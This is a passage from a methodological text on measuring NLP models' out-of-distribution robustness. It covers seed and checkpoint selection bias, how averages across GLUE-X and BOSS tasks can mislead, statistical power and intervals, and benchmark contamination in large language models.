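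Seeds alone probably don't explain why ordinary BERT scored 52.4% on the whole of HANS in *UNMASK* and over 62% in two other papers, since the standard deviation of that overall score was only 1.65 points. Training settings are a likely cause. Ravuru and Srivastava list five epochs with 1,024 examples per update, which makes about 1,900 updates, but a warm-up of 2,000 updates, during which the learning rate gradually rises to its full value. If these settings are right, training ended before the learning rate reached that value. BERT's in-distribution score on MNLI was still normal, so it gave no sign that more training might have improved the HANS score.

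### Choosing a checkpoint or setting without OOD data

Researchers usually try several learning rates, seeds and checkpoints, and report only the model with the best validation score. This is fair if the validation data come from the ID dataset, but it may not find the model that does best on OOD data. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on standard validation sets and challenge sets correlate less than expected, so they question the usual selection procedure. BERT can keep improving on HANS long after its MNLI accuracy has levelled off, so choosing a checkpoint by MNLI score could easily mean stopping too early.

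If ID and OOD scores are unrelated across the candidates, choosing a model by its ID score is no better than picking one at random, and it is worse than random if the scores are inversely related, as Teney and colleagues found on some datasets.

The effect of selection is clearest in work on images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to improve OOD accuracy. The researchers used seven collections of images, each with several domains, such as photos and cartoons. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random settings and chose among them in three ways. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

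The table shows their results for Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for finding features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain.

| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Advantage of IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | −0.2 |
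| Leaving out one training domain at a time and testing on it | 34.2% | 36.3% | +2.1 |
| Validation data from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | +11.7 |

IRM has a large advantage only if the researcher can choose its settings with data from the test domain. Even then, comparing IRM's 70.2% with ordinary training's 52.0% would exaggerate the advantage, because 6.5 points of the 18-point gap come from giving only IRM access to the test domain.

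No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average across the seven collections, under any of the three selection procedures. In the published version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report the same result for fourteen algorithms. On four of the collections, their ordinary training also beat the best earlier results they list. They suspect this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning. Some gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned baseline.

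The exact numbers may not carry over to language, but GLUE-style studies make the same choices. Researchers could leave out one domain at a time using MNLI's five training genres, but this would probably do little to reveal shortcuts, since the genres share many of them.

### Picking the best of several runs

Choosing a model by its score on an OOD test set turns that set into a validation set. The chosen model's score then overestimates what the training method normally achieves, and the bias grows with the number of models tried.

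A small simulation shows by how much. Suppose that a method's accuracy on OOD set A varies between seeds with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points, following a normal curve. A researcher trains k models, keeps the one with the best score on A and then tests it on OOD set B, which has the same mean and standard deviation. Let r be the correlation between the scores on A and B across seeds. Over many repetitions, the average results approach these values:

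| Models trained (k) | Best score on A | Same model on B, r = 0 | Same model on B, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 63.4% | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| 5 | 64.7% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| 10 | 66.2% | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| 20 | 67.5% | 60.0% | 63.7% |

If the researcher tries 20 versions of a new method but trains the baseline only once, the new method will appear 7.5 points better on average even if it does nothing. The chosen model may still be better on A, and someone who will use it on that kind of text has good reason to choose it. But its advantage on B is only half as large if r is 0.5, and it has none if r is 0. The same columns apply to selection by ID score if A is the ID validation set and B is the OOD test set.

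Giving both methods 20 tries removes the bias but not the noise. In the simulation, the best scores of two identical methods still typically differ by about 3 points. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, demonstrated this with an older kind of network on seven tasks of labelling words in a sentence. They trained 100,000 models per task, divided them into two groups and compared the groups as if they came from different methods. On a standard English dataset of names, they found a significant difference at the 5% level between single runs in 31% of comparisons. When they picked the best of 50 runs from each group by validation score, they still found one in 22%. The test correctly showed that one trained model was better than the other, but both came from the same method.

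Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers specify how a method's settings should be chosen, and disclose any use of test-domain data in choosing them. A researcher who wants to select by OOD score can use one OOD dataset for selection and a different one for the final test. Splitting a single dataset such as HANS into two halves is less useful because both halves contain the same templates, so a model that happens to score well on one half will score about as well on the other.

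The number of runs matters as much as how the researcher chooses among them. Suppose two methods each have a standard deviation of 12 points between seeds, as BERT did on the lexical-overlap non-entailments. With three independent runs of each, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is about 19 points either way, even if we know the standard deviation exactly. Ten runs of each reduce it to between 10 and 11 points.

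## What does a small average gain across tasks show?

Many papers summarise a comparison with an average, reporting that a new model or method scores one or two points higher across eight tasks or fifteen datasets. The gain may be about one point on every task, or large on one task and mixed on the others, and readers need the separate scores to tell which. To judge whether the gain would appear on other data, they also need to know how much it varies between datasets.

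### How one task can decide an average

ELECTRA-large has the highest average OOD score of the fine-tuned models in GLUE-X, 1.81 points above T5-large. The table, from results by Yang and colleagues, shows where the lead comes from.

| Trained on | ELECTRA-large | T5-large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.67 | 93.83 | +0.84 |
| MNLI | 76.94 | 76.36 | +0.58 |
| QNLI | 80.44 | 81.72 | −1.28 |
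| RTE | 78.74 | 81.52 | −2.78 |
| MRPC | 69.96 | 72.66 | −2.70 |
| QQP | 77.24 | 72.26 | +4.98 |
| STS-B | 81.14 | 77.86 | +3.28 |
| CoLA | 37.85 | 26.30 | +11.55 |
| Average of all eight | 74.62 | 72.81 | +1.81 |
| Average without CoLA | 79.88 | 79.46 | +0.42 |

CoLA alone contributes 1.44 of the 1.81 points (11.55 / 8). Without it, the lead shrinks to 0.42 points, and T5-large is ahead on three of the seven remaining tasks.

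All three ELECTRA models do well for their size on the OOD test for CoLA. ELECTRA-small, with 13 million weights, scores 22.48, while BERT-large, with 335 million, scores 16.77. This may be because ELECTRA's pretraining teaches it to spot words that another network has swapped in, rather than to predict hidden words. The test poses a similar problem, since it consists of exam sentences completed with right or wrong answers. If this is the explanation, ELECTRA-large's advantage is real but narrow, and the average makes it look broader than it is.

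Including CoLA reverses the order of two lower-ranked models. ELECTRA-small averages 65.06 across the eight tasks and XLNet-base 64.57, although XLNet-base scores higher on five of them. Without CoLA, XLNet-base leads by 0.7 points.

### Why a point is not worth the same on every task

The GLUE-X average mixes accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation, and a point of one is not equivalent to a point of another. If a test has two equally common labels and a model is equally accurate on both, its Matthews correlation is

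2a − 1,

where a is its accuracy. Guessing then scores 0 instead of 50, and each point of accuracy adds two points of correlation. Under these assumptions, ELECTRA-large's 37.85 on CoLA would correspond to an accuracy of 68.9% and T5-large's 26.30 to 63.2%. The difference of 11.55 points would become 5.8, and ELECTRA-large's average lead would fall from 1.81 to about 1.1 points without any change in either model's answers.

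Even if every task used accuracy, weighting tasks equally would not give them equal influence on the ranking, because a task on which all models score alike hardly affects their order. The models' OOD scores span 28 points on CoLA but only about 7 on QNLI.

*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) notes that SuperGLUE's developers weighted its tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them. Equal weighting is a reasonable default, but it doesn't make the tasks comparable.

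### Average ranks

One way to avoid mixing units is to compare ranks. Yang and colleagues rank the models on each task and average the ranks:

rank_F = (rank₁ + rank₂ + … + rankₙ) / n.

They call this the Friedman rank, after a statistical test that uses it. ELECTRA-large and T5-large are almost level, with OOD ranks of 2.13 and 2.38. XLNet-base now ranks ahead of ELECTRA-small, at 12.75 against 13.88, because ELECTRA-small's large lead on CoLA counts only for the number of models it beats there.

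Ranks also have a weakness, because they depend on which other models are in the comparison. On QQP, for example, RoBERTa-large scores between ELECTRA-large and T5-large, which puts them one place further apart. If we remove RoBERTa-large, the two models tie at an average rank of 2.00, even though their scores haven't changed.

Tests based on average ranks can also be very weak when there are many models and few tasks. With 19 models and eight tasks, the Nemenyi test, a common choice for deciding which models differ, requires a difference of about 10 places in average rank. It therefore couldn't separate ELECTRA-large from BERT-large, whose average rank is 11.38, even though ELECTRA-large scores higher on all eight tasks. The required difference is so large because the test limits false alarms across all 171 pairs of models. If someone had planned to compare only these two, eight wins out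 of eight would be good evidence of a difference, since that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Geometric and harmonic means

Shavrina and Malykh propose replacing the usual average with a geometric or harmonic mean. For scores x₁ to xₙ, the three are

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

geometric mean = (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ).

The geometric and harmonic means penalise uneven results. Scores of 90 and 50 have an arithmetic mean of 70, a geometric mean of 67.1 and a harmonic mean of 64.3, while two scores of 70 have a mean of 70 by all three measures.

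The choice of mean greatly changed the human baseline's rank on the GLUE leaderboard of May 2021. By arithmetic mean, the human baseline ranked 16th with 87.10, while the best model, DeBERTa, scored 90.80. Using the geometric mean, Shavrina and Malykh ranked the human baseline first with 86.91 and DeBERTa second with 86.25. They conclude that models had not yet reached the human level.

The switch to a geometric mean doesn't seem to cause the reversal, however. On the eight columns of GLUE scores they print, DeBERTa's geometric mean is about 89.7 and the human mean about 85.1, so the reversal must come from other scores. They count 11 GLUE tasks, which suggests that they included the diagnostic set, a collection of difficult sentence pairs that the official average leaves out. The cause is clear in their SuperGLUE results, where the new means cover ten columns, including two diagnostic sets.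 The ordinary average of these ten already puts people ahead, 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight official tasks, DeBERTa leads by either mean.

For GLUE-X, a geometric mean makes the problem with CoLA worse because it compares ratios. ELECTRA-large's CoLA score is 44% higher than T5-large's, while the next largest difference, on QQP, is 7%. ELECTRA-large's overall lead grows from 1.8 points to about 3.5, and CoLA's share of that lead rises from 80% to 91%. A Matthews correlation can also be zero, which makes the geometric mean zero, or negative, which leaves the mean without a sensible value.

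A ranking of models can still depend on the choice of mean as well as on the models. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four language models on questions in 12 languages and simulated how often each ranking would recur. One order of the two middle-ranked models appeared in 75% of simulations with the arithmetic mean but in 5% with the geometric mean.

Reporting a separate score for each task avoids all of these choices. A table of eight differences takes little space, and readers can see immediately that CoLA is unusual. KILT, a benchmark for knowledge-intensive tasks, publishes only separate scores. With separate scores, readers have to decide which tasks matter, which is sensible if the model is meant for a particular use.

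### Five robustness methods in BOSS

Averages are harder to interpret when the gain is small and the question is whether a training method works at all. Yuan and colleagues compared five methods with ordinary fine-tuning on BOSS, which has 15 OOD datasets. The counts and average changes below come from their published scores.

| Method | How it changes training | OOD sets | Rise / fall / equal | Average change |
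|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the word vectors | 15 | 9 / 6 / 0 | +0.92 |
| Label smoothing | Asks for slightly less than 100% confidence in the correct label | 15 | 7 / 8 / 0 | −0.24 |
| Focal loss | Gives less weight to examples the model already finds easy | 15 | 8 / 6 / 1 | −0.44 |
| EDA | Adds copies of the text with words replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted | 9 | 2 / 4 / 3 | −1.29 |
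| Ensemble | Trains the model together with one that captures dataset biases | 9 | 1 / 8 / 0 | −10.53 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning remains a strong baseline and that FreeLB is the most effective of the five methods. FreeLB improves 13 of their 20 scores, which include results on the in-distribution datasets.

Single datasets strongly affect several of these averages. Focal loss raises more OOD scores than it lowers, but its average is negative because it loses 8 points on CoNLL, a set of news articles with labelled names. Without CoNLL, it would have an average gain of 0.1 points. EDA's average combines a gain of 9 points on legal contracts with a loss of 17 on WANLI. The three scores where EDA equals the baseline are all in toxic comment detection, where even the ID score matches to two decimal places. That is very unlikely if EDA changed the training at all,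 so the printed scores may be a copying error.

### FreeLB on fifteen datasets

FreeLB is a form of adversarial training. For each batch of examples, it looks for small changes to the word vectors that increase the model's loss, and trains the model to give the right label despite them. This is meant to make the model depend less on fine details of the ID data. The table shows its effect on each OOD dataset.

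| Task | Change in score on each OOD dataset | Task average |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DynaSent +0.56, SemEval −2.02, SST +1.50 | +0.01 |
| Toxic comments | AdvCivil +6.08, Implicit Hate −1.55, ToxiGen −0.85 | +1.23 |
| NLI | ANLI −0.06, ContractNLI +3.88, WANLI +0.26 | +1.36 |
| Named entities | CoNLL −2.44, E-NER +2.83, WNUT +2.32 | +0.90 |
| Question answering | AdvQA −0.12, NewsQA +1.26, SearchQA +2.10 | +1.08 |

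The average gain is 0.92 points, but it falls to 0.55 without AdvCivil. Scores rose on nine of the 15 datasets, which is weak evidence on its own. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, a method with no effect would still produce at least nine rises about 30% of the time.

We can use the variation between datasets to put a margin of error on the average. If d̄ is the average of n differences and s their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

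d̄ ± t × s/√n,

where t is about 2 for large n and grows as n shrinks. The 15 differences have a standard deviation of 2.31, and t is 2.14. The interval therefore runs from about −0.4 to 2.2 and includes zero.

However, the 15 differences are not independent, because the three test sets of a task share one ID dataset and probably one trained model. A common remedy is to average within each task first and treat the five task averages as the data. Their mean is again 0.92, but their standard deviation is only 0.53. With a critical t value of 2.78, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.6 and excludes zero. By the usual rule, FreeLB's gain is therefore significant when the unit of analysis is the task, but not when it is the dataset.

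### Why the two intervals disagree

Grouping datasets by task usually widens the interval. If FreeLB helped on all three sentiment test sets and hurt on all three for toxic comment detection, the task averages would differ a lot, and five tasks would provide much less information than 15 datasets. Here, however, the gains and losses largely cancel within each task. In sentiment, for example, gains of 0.56 and 1.50 offset a loss of 2.02, so the average is almost zero.

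This cancellation is probably luck. Given the spread within tasks, averages of three datasets should have a standard deviation of about 1.5, three times the actual figure. A spread between tasks this small would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, but there is no obvious reason why FreeLB's effects should balance out within every task, and a standard deviation estimated from five numbers is very imprecise.

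The narrow interval also depends on AdvCivil, a test set of 823 comments. Without AdvCivil, the toxic comment average falls from +1.23 to −1.20, the interval based on tasks becomes −0.9 to 1.7, and the result is no longer significant. FreeLB may well help a little, but these results don't show that it does.

Neither interval shows how much retraining the models would change the gain on the same datasets. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many runs these scores represent. Suppose each score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the three scores of a task rise and fall together. With one run per method and task, the average gain would then have a 95% margin of ±2.5 points from seeds alone. With five runs, the margin would be ±1.1 points, still more than the gain.

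The baseline is also uncertain, because the revised paper of October 2023 gives two sets of scores for it. Ordinary fine-tuning scores 57.47% on AdvCivil in the comparison of training methods, but 50.67% in the table that compares fine-tuned models with larger language models. That table's caption identifies the baseline as the same one. The other three toxic comment scores also differ, by 1.5 to 3.1 points. The difference on AdvCivil is larger than FreeLB's gain there, and with the second set of baseline scores FreeLB's average gain would be 1.7 points instead of 0.9.

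### What does the average estimate?

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take an average like this. One argument in its favour is that a small gain can be real but undetectable on a single dataset. Sälevä and colleagues analysed 61 named-entity recognition datasets in 51 languages, and suggest that a difference of less than 3 or 4 points on one dataset would not be statistically significant. But averaged over all 61, a difference of only 0.79 points between two pretrained models, Glot500 and XLM-R, was 2.4 times its standard error. Several improvements too small to notice separately can also add up to a much better model.

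Choosing in advance which datasets to average also prevents researchers from picking favourable results. If a paper reported only FreeLB's best OOD dataset for each task, the average gain would be 3.3 points instead of 0.9. Reporting separate scores prevents this only if researchers publish all of them.

A small average lead is credible when it is consistent across tasks. In GLUE-X, ALBERT-base beats DistilBERT by an average of 3.4 points and is ahead on seven of eight tasks. With tasks as the unit of analysis, the 95% interval is about 1.3 to 5.5 points, and the average lead is still 3.2 points without CoLA. ELECTRA-large leads T5-large by an average of 1.8 points, but the interval is −2.2 to 5.8, which includes zero.

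The formula for these intervals assumes that the tasks are an independent random sample from some population, but the GLUE tasks were not drawn at random from all language tasks. They are also related, since some of the test sets in GLUE-X serve two tasks. The BOSS datasets were chosen partly for their difficulty. An average over such a collection doesn't estimate how much a method would help on a typical dataset, and a different selection could rank the methods differently.

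This objection is strongest against broad claims. More seeds and test examples can settle whether FreeLB raised the average on these 15 datasets. The claim that FreeLB improves OOD performance is a prediction about other datasets. It relies on the assumption that they resemble these 15, which no formula can check. If the gains vary a lot even among the 15, there is little reason to expect a consistent gain elsewhere.

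### Separating the sources of variation

Sälevä and colleagues make this distinction measurable by splitting the variance of a score x into three parts:

Var(x) = ν² + σ² + τ².

Here ν is the standard deviation between datasets or languages, σ the standard deviation between seeds, and τ the standard deviation from the choice of test examples. They estimated σ by running each model several times and τ by resampling the test examples. For XLM-R, fine-tuned separately on each of the 61 named-entity datasets, ν was 7.1 points, and σ and τ averaged 1.2 points each.

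Glot500 led by 0.79 points when both models were trained on all the datasets combined. Sälevä and colleagues then tested how much comparisons between models depend on the choice of datasets by repeatedly drawing 10 of the 61 at random. The average lead was the same, but the ratio of the lead to its standard error fell from 2.4 to 1.15, so a researcher who happened to use 10 of these datasets could easily have found no clear winner.

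The large value of ν doesn't itself make a comparison unreliable. If the same datasets are hard for every model, that variation cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's. The comparison's reliability depends on how much the difference in scores varies across datasets. With 10 datasets, the standard error of Glot500's lead was about 0.7 points, which implies that the lead varied by a little over 2 points from dataset to dataset. This is far less than 7, but still more than twice the average lead.

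### How large a gain can a test detect?

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Card and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that several GLUE test sets are too small for most comparisons with the best existing models to have adequate power.

For two models tested on the same n examples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

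√((d − δ²)/n),

where d is the share of examples on which exactly one model is right and δ is the true difference. Suppose that d is 10% and that one model is truly 2 points better.

| Test set | Examples | Standard error | Smallest significant difference | Power to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE validation set | 277 | 1.9 points | 3.7 points | about 18% |
| MNLI development set | 9,815 | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | almost 100% |

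On RTE, more than four out of five such comparisons would fail to detect the improvement. Those that detected it would overestimate it, because a measured difference must be at least 3.7 points to be significant, which is nearly twice the true improvement. If papers mainly report significant results, published gains will therefore be too large.

FreeLB's effects vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the true average gain is 0.92 points, a researcher would need about 50 independent datasets to detect it with 80% power, over three times as many as BOSS has for OOD testing. For a claim about tasks in general, GLUE-X has only eight data points, despite its millions of test examples.

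### Counting the datasets where a gain is real

If an average is hard to interpret, we can instead ask how many datasets a method helps on. Counting the significant results is misleading, because with 15 independent tests at a 5% threshold, one per dataset, a method with no effect on any dataset would still produce at least one false positive about half the time.

Dror and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, describe a count that allows for this. They sort the p-values, one per dataset, from smallest to largest. To claim an effect on at least u of N datasets, they multiply the u-th smallest p-value by N − u + 1 and check that the result is no more than 0.05. They start at u = 1 and increase u until the check first fails.

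| Datasets claimed (u) | u-th smallest p-value | Multiplied by | Result | Claim allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 4 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 3 | 0.036 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 | No |
| 5 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 | No |

Four of the p-values are below 0.05, but the method supports a claim about only three datasets. It works even if the datasets are related, which suits benchmarks like GLUE-X. Its conclusion applies only to the listed datasets, because it doesn't treat them as a sample from a population. It also doesn't account for the size of the gains, so three tiny improvements on large test sets count as much as three big ones.

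If the claim is about a training method and not just one trained model, the p-values also have to reflect variation between seeds.

### Paired runs with a few seeds

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a cheap way to test a small improvement with only a few runs. The researcher trains the baseline and the new method with the same seed, subtracts one score from the other, and repeats this for k seeds. Pairing helps because

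Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y),

where X and Y are the two scores. If both have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard deviation of 2 points, compared with 2.8 for independent runs. The benefit disappears if the methods use their random numbers so differently that a lucky seed for one is no luckier than average for the other.

Du's protocol then resamples the k differences to compute a bootstrap interval for their average, corrected for bias and skew. It also runs a sign-flip test. If the new method had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the test repeatedly flips the signs at random. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The protocol allows a claim of improvement only if the whole interval is above zero and the p-value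 is below 0.05.

Du tried this with three seeds on small image and text classifiers. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, combining label smoothing with random word dropping raised accuracy by an average of 1.03 points (interval 0.76 to 1.20). An ordinary t-test that ignored the pairing gave p = 0.003, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24, so Du could not claim an improvement under the protocol. The same was true of all Du's other comparisons.

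The protocol couldn't have found a significant gain with three seeds, whatever the results. Three differences have only 2³ = 8 patterns of signs. Even if all three differences are positive, two of those patterns (all positive and all negative) give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/8 = 0.25, apart from small errors due to random sampling. With five seeds, the minimum is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is still above 0.05, although Du expects the protocol to detect moderate effects from five seeds on. At least six seeds are needed to reach 0.05, and with six the new method must win every time. The non-significant results therefore don't show that the gains were noise.

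With so few runs, the bootstrap has the opposite problem, and its interval is usually too narrow because it can't produce an average outside the range of the three observed differences. If 0.76 and 1.20 were the smallest and largest differences on AG News, the bootstrap interval would stay between them, while a paired t-interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.6.

The study also doesn't establish how often the methods it compares give false alarms. As a control, Du trained the same model twice with the same seed, and the differences were exactly zero. This confirms that the code is reproducible, but measuring false alarms would require comparing identical methods with different seeds, so that the scores vary by chance. The advice to train both methods on the same seeds and publish every difference is sound. With at least six seeds, and preferably ten or more, the sign-flip test can also give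 a positive result.

### A slight gain from training the head first

GLUE-X contains a second small gain that is hard to judge, this one from linear probing followed by fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the classifier head starts with random weights, and the first updates adjust the pretrained network to suit it. Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that this can damage features that would have been useful on OOD data. They proposed training only the head first, with the network fixed (linear probing), and then fine-tuning as usual. The head already works reasonably well when fine-tuning starts, so the network needs to change less.

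Yang and colleagues compared linear probing with ordinary fine-tuning, using RoBERTa-base on MNLI. Linear probing alone did worse on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. In some earlier work on images, it did better than fine-tuning under large shifts. They suggest that language tasks are more complex and that a fixed network limits what the model can learn. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning, which they list among their main findings.

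The evidence for the two-step method is thinner than for FreeLB. It comes from one pretrained model and one training task, and the main text shows the gain only in a bar chart, without exact scores or the number of runs. The OOD score for MNLI also includes the mismatched section, which leaves a method little room to improve robustness. The two-step method has a plausible explanation, which makes a small benefit easier to believe, but a difference between two bars for one model can't show whether the gain would hold with a different seed. Yang and colleagues already had test sets and baselines for the other seven GLUE-X tasks, so they could have checked whether the gain extends beyond MNLI.

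## What changes when the model is a large language model?

BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, so researchers could be fairly sure that its pretraining data did not include MNLI. Large language models are pretrained on much of the public web, including pages that contain benchmark datasets, which makes it hard to say which test sets are OOD. They can also do a task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, which may generalise better or worse than fine-tuning.

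### OOD relative to which data?

A fine-tuned model has learned from both pretraining data and fine-tuning data, and a test set can be OOD for one but not the other. For a model fine-tuned on MNLI, the photo captions in SNLI are OOD for the fine-tuning data. But SNLI has been on the web since 2015, so the pretraining data may contain its test examples and their labels. A high score on SNLI could then reflect what the model learned about inference from MNLI, or what it memorised from SNLI. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem for BOSS. The only shift they consider confirmed for large language models is the one between the pretraining data and texts published afterwards.

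*WinoWhat* (2025), a study of a common-sense benchmark, describes a scale of contamination, from information about a benchmark or its task to the test examples with their labels. SST-2's sentences come from film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes, so a model may have been trained on the reviews without SST-2's labels. If the page also showed a rating, the model may still have been exposed to the answers.

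Memorised answers also distort the drop in accuracy. If a model remembers the answers to a random share c of a test set and gets a share a of the rest right, its score is

c + (1 − c)a.

Without contamination, a model might score 90% on ID data and 70% on OOD data. If it has memorised a fifth of the OOD answers, its OOD score rises to 76% and the drop shrinks from 20 points to 14. If it has memorised a fifth of the answers in both test sets, it scores 92% and 76%, a drop of 16 points. Contamination can therefore make a model look more robust even when it affects both test sets equally. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model can look robust simply because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and may still fail when the user's goals or the way of interacting with it change.

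Researchers can be certain which inputs are out of distribution if they control the pretraining data too. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch, letter by letter, on stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. The researchers then added errors to a chosen percentage of the words, so they knew the errors were new to the model. Nobody can do this for a model already pretrained on web text.

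### Checking for contamination

The most direct check is to search the pretraining data for the test examples. GPT-3's developers looked for 13-grams (sequences of 13 words) that occur in both. *WinoWhat* points out that this requires access to all the pretraining data and can miss rephrased copies. It also works poorly for NLI, because at least half of SNLI's neutral hypotheses have nine words or fewer and so contain no 13-grams. Unless researchers adapt the method to short texts, it can find only the premises. Premises often come from existing documents, so finding one on the web doesn't show that the model has seen the hypothesis or the label.

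Developers of closed models don't disclose their training data, so researchers also try to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. One such method, Min-K%++, measures how predictable the model finds each word piece xₜ of a text:

zₜ = (log p(xₜ | earlier text) − μₜ) / σₜ,

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the model's own predictions at that position. The method averages the lowest k% of these values. A high average means that even the least expected words didn't surprise the model much, which suggests that it has seen the text. Another method, Time Travel in LLMs, gives the model the name of a dataset and the beginning of an example, and compares its continuation with the real one.

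Such evidence is often ambiguous, since a model can predict "A man is sleeping" without having seen it in a dataset. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that it can be hard to tell whether a text was in a modern model's training data, and that small changes in wording can affect the result. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that further training on human feedback can erase the signals these methods use. It adds that masked or otherwise altered copies of test examples can raise scores almost as much as clean data from the same domain, so finding no exact copies doesn't rule out contamination.

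Boglioni and colleagues tried Min-K%++ and Time Travel in LLMs on OPT and OLMo2, but most of the results were inconclusive. OLMo2's pretraining data are public, but searching them was harder than expected because most solutions need an enormous index. They argue that the models hadn't memorised the OOD test sets outright, since this would have made the task trivial. This is convincing for low scores, since OPT 30B can't have been recalling PAWS's labels when it scored 49.7%, but less so for the same model's 86.0% on MNLI, which could include some remembered examples.

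A suspiciously good score doesn't prove contamination. Ghosh and colleagues suspect contamination in Qwen-2.5-7B because it did much better on MNLI than the other models they tested, and MNLI came out six years before it. But MNLI is older than all the models in their study. Qwen-2.5-7B may simply be a better model, since it was also the best of their 18 models at learning an artificial language from examples in the prompt, where contamination was impossible.

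The most recent evidence is mildly reassuring. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) tested language models on altered versions of MNLI, QQP and other data, and found no link between exposure to the benchmarks and robustness. The researchers call this evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but not proof that the models hadn't seen the benchmarks. Their search covered the pretraining data of OLMo 2 but not of OLMo 3, used only two 13-grams from each field of an example, and could detect only exact copies. For the other models they relied on indirect indicators, which they describe as noisy.

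### What newer test data would fix

Researchers can avoid these checks by testing on examples published after the model's last stage of training, because the model can't have memorised answers to examples that didn't exist. Examples published after pretraining but before the last stage aren't safe, since contamination can also enter in between. The timing is hard to guarantee for models that run on a company's servers, as the provider may change the model without changing its name. The new test set also stops protecting against memorisation once later models train on web pages that contain it.

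Private labels give less protection, because many ID scores come from GLUE's validation sets, whose labels are public.

New examples don't remove artefacts, because crowdworkers following MNLI's instructions in 2026 would probably repeat the original crowdworkers' writing habits. The new examples may also closely resemble old ones, or be labelled by a different rule.

New test examples may also be harder, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the old score was inflated. Suppose a large language model scores 90% on MNLI and 82% on new examples. BERT can serve as a reference because its pretraining corpus is unlikely to have included MNLI. If a fine-tuned BERT model scores 84% on MNLI and 80% on the new examples, difficulty explains about 4 of the large model's 8-point drop, and contamination might explain the rest. This assumes that the harder examples lower both models' scores by about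 the same amount. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* also included fresh examples, which addressed possible contamination in its most important comparison but not in MNLI itself.

### Fine-tuning against prompting in BOSS

With in-context learning, a test is ID if the prompt examples come from the same dataset as the test questions. The first version of the BOSS paper, from June 2023, compares in-context learning with fine-tuning on full datasets. The table gives each task's ID score and the average of its three OOD scores, calculated from Yuan and colleagues' results.

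| Task | Small fine-tuned model: ID / OOD | Fine-tuned T5 with 3 billion weights: ID / OOD | Prompted text-davinci-003: ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 / 57.5 | 90.6 / 58.7 | 84.6 / 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 / 59.6 | 86.3 / 64.8 | 78.2 / 68.3 |
| NLI | 89.4 / 45.5 | 90.6 / 51.9 | 71.2 / 53.2 |
| Named entities | 79.9 / 54.2 | 46.8 / 46.6 | 48.6 / 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 / 50.8 | 94.4 / 52.9 | 82.3 / 60.6 |

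The small fine-tuned models beat a prompted OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on every ID dataset. Text-davinci-003 did better on nine of the 15 OOD datasets, but on none of the named-entity ones.

Comparing a prompted large model with a small fine-tuned one changes both the method and the model. In NLI, fine-tuning a larger T5 cuts the prompted model's OOD lead from 7.7 points to 1.3, but in sentiment analysis it hardly helps. A large model may also be able to answer some questions from pretraining, without using the passage, in SearchQA, whose questions come from an archive of a television quiz. Text-davinci-003 scored 69.6 on this dataset, compared with 37.5 for the small fine-tuned model.

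When Yuan and colleagues took prompt examples from the OOD dataset's training data, text-davinci-003 usually did no better than with ID examples, except in question answering. A handful of examples may show a model what kind of answer to give without teaching it much about a domain, which would make a small drop in performance between domains unsurprising.

### Small drops and low scores

A model can also perform poorly and still show a small drop, and one that guesses at random would show none. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon and colleagues gave prompted models four examples and compared them with the best fine-tuned model for each task. In NLI, the fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 91.0 within a genre to 89.0 across genres. The prompted Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, made far more mistakes, but its F1 fell only from 56.6 to 56.3.

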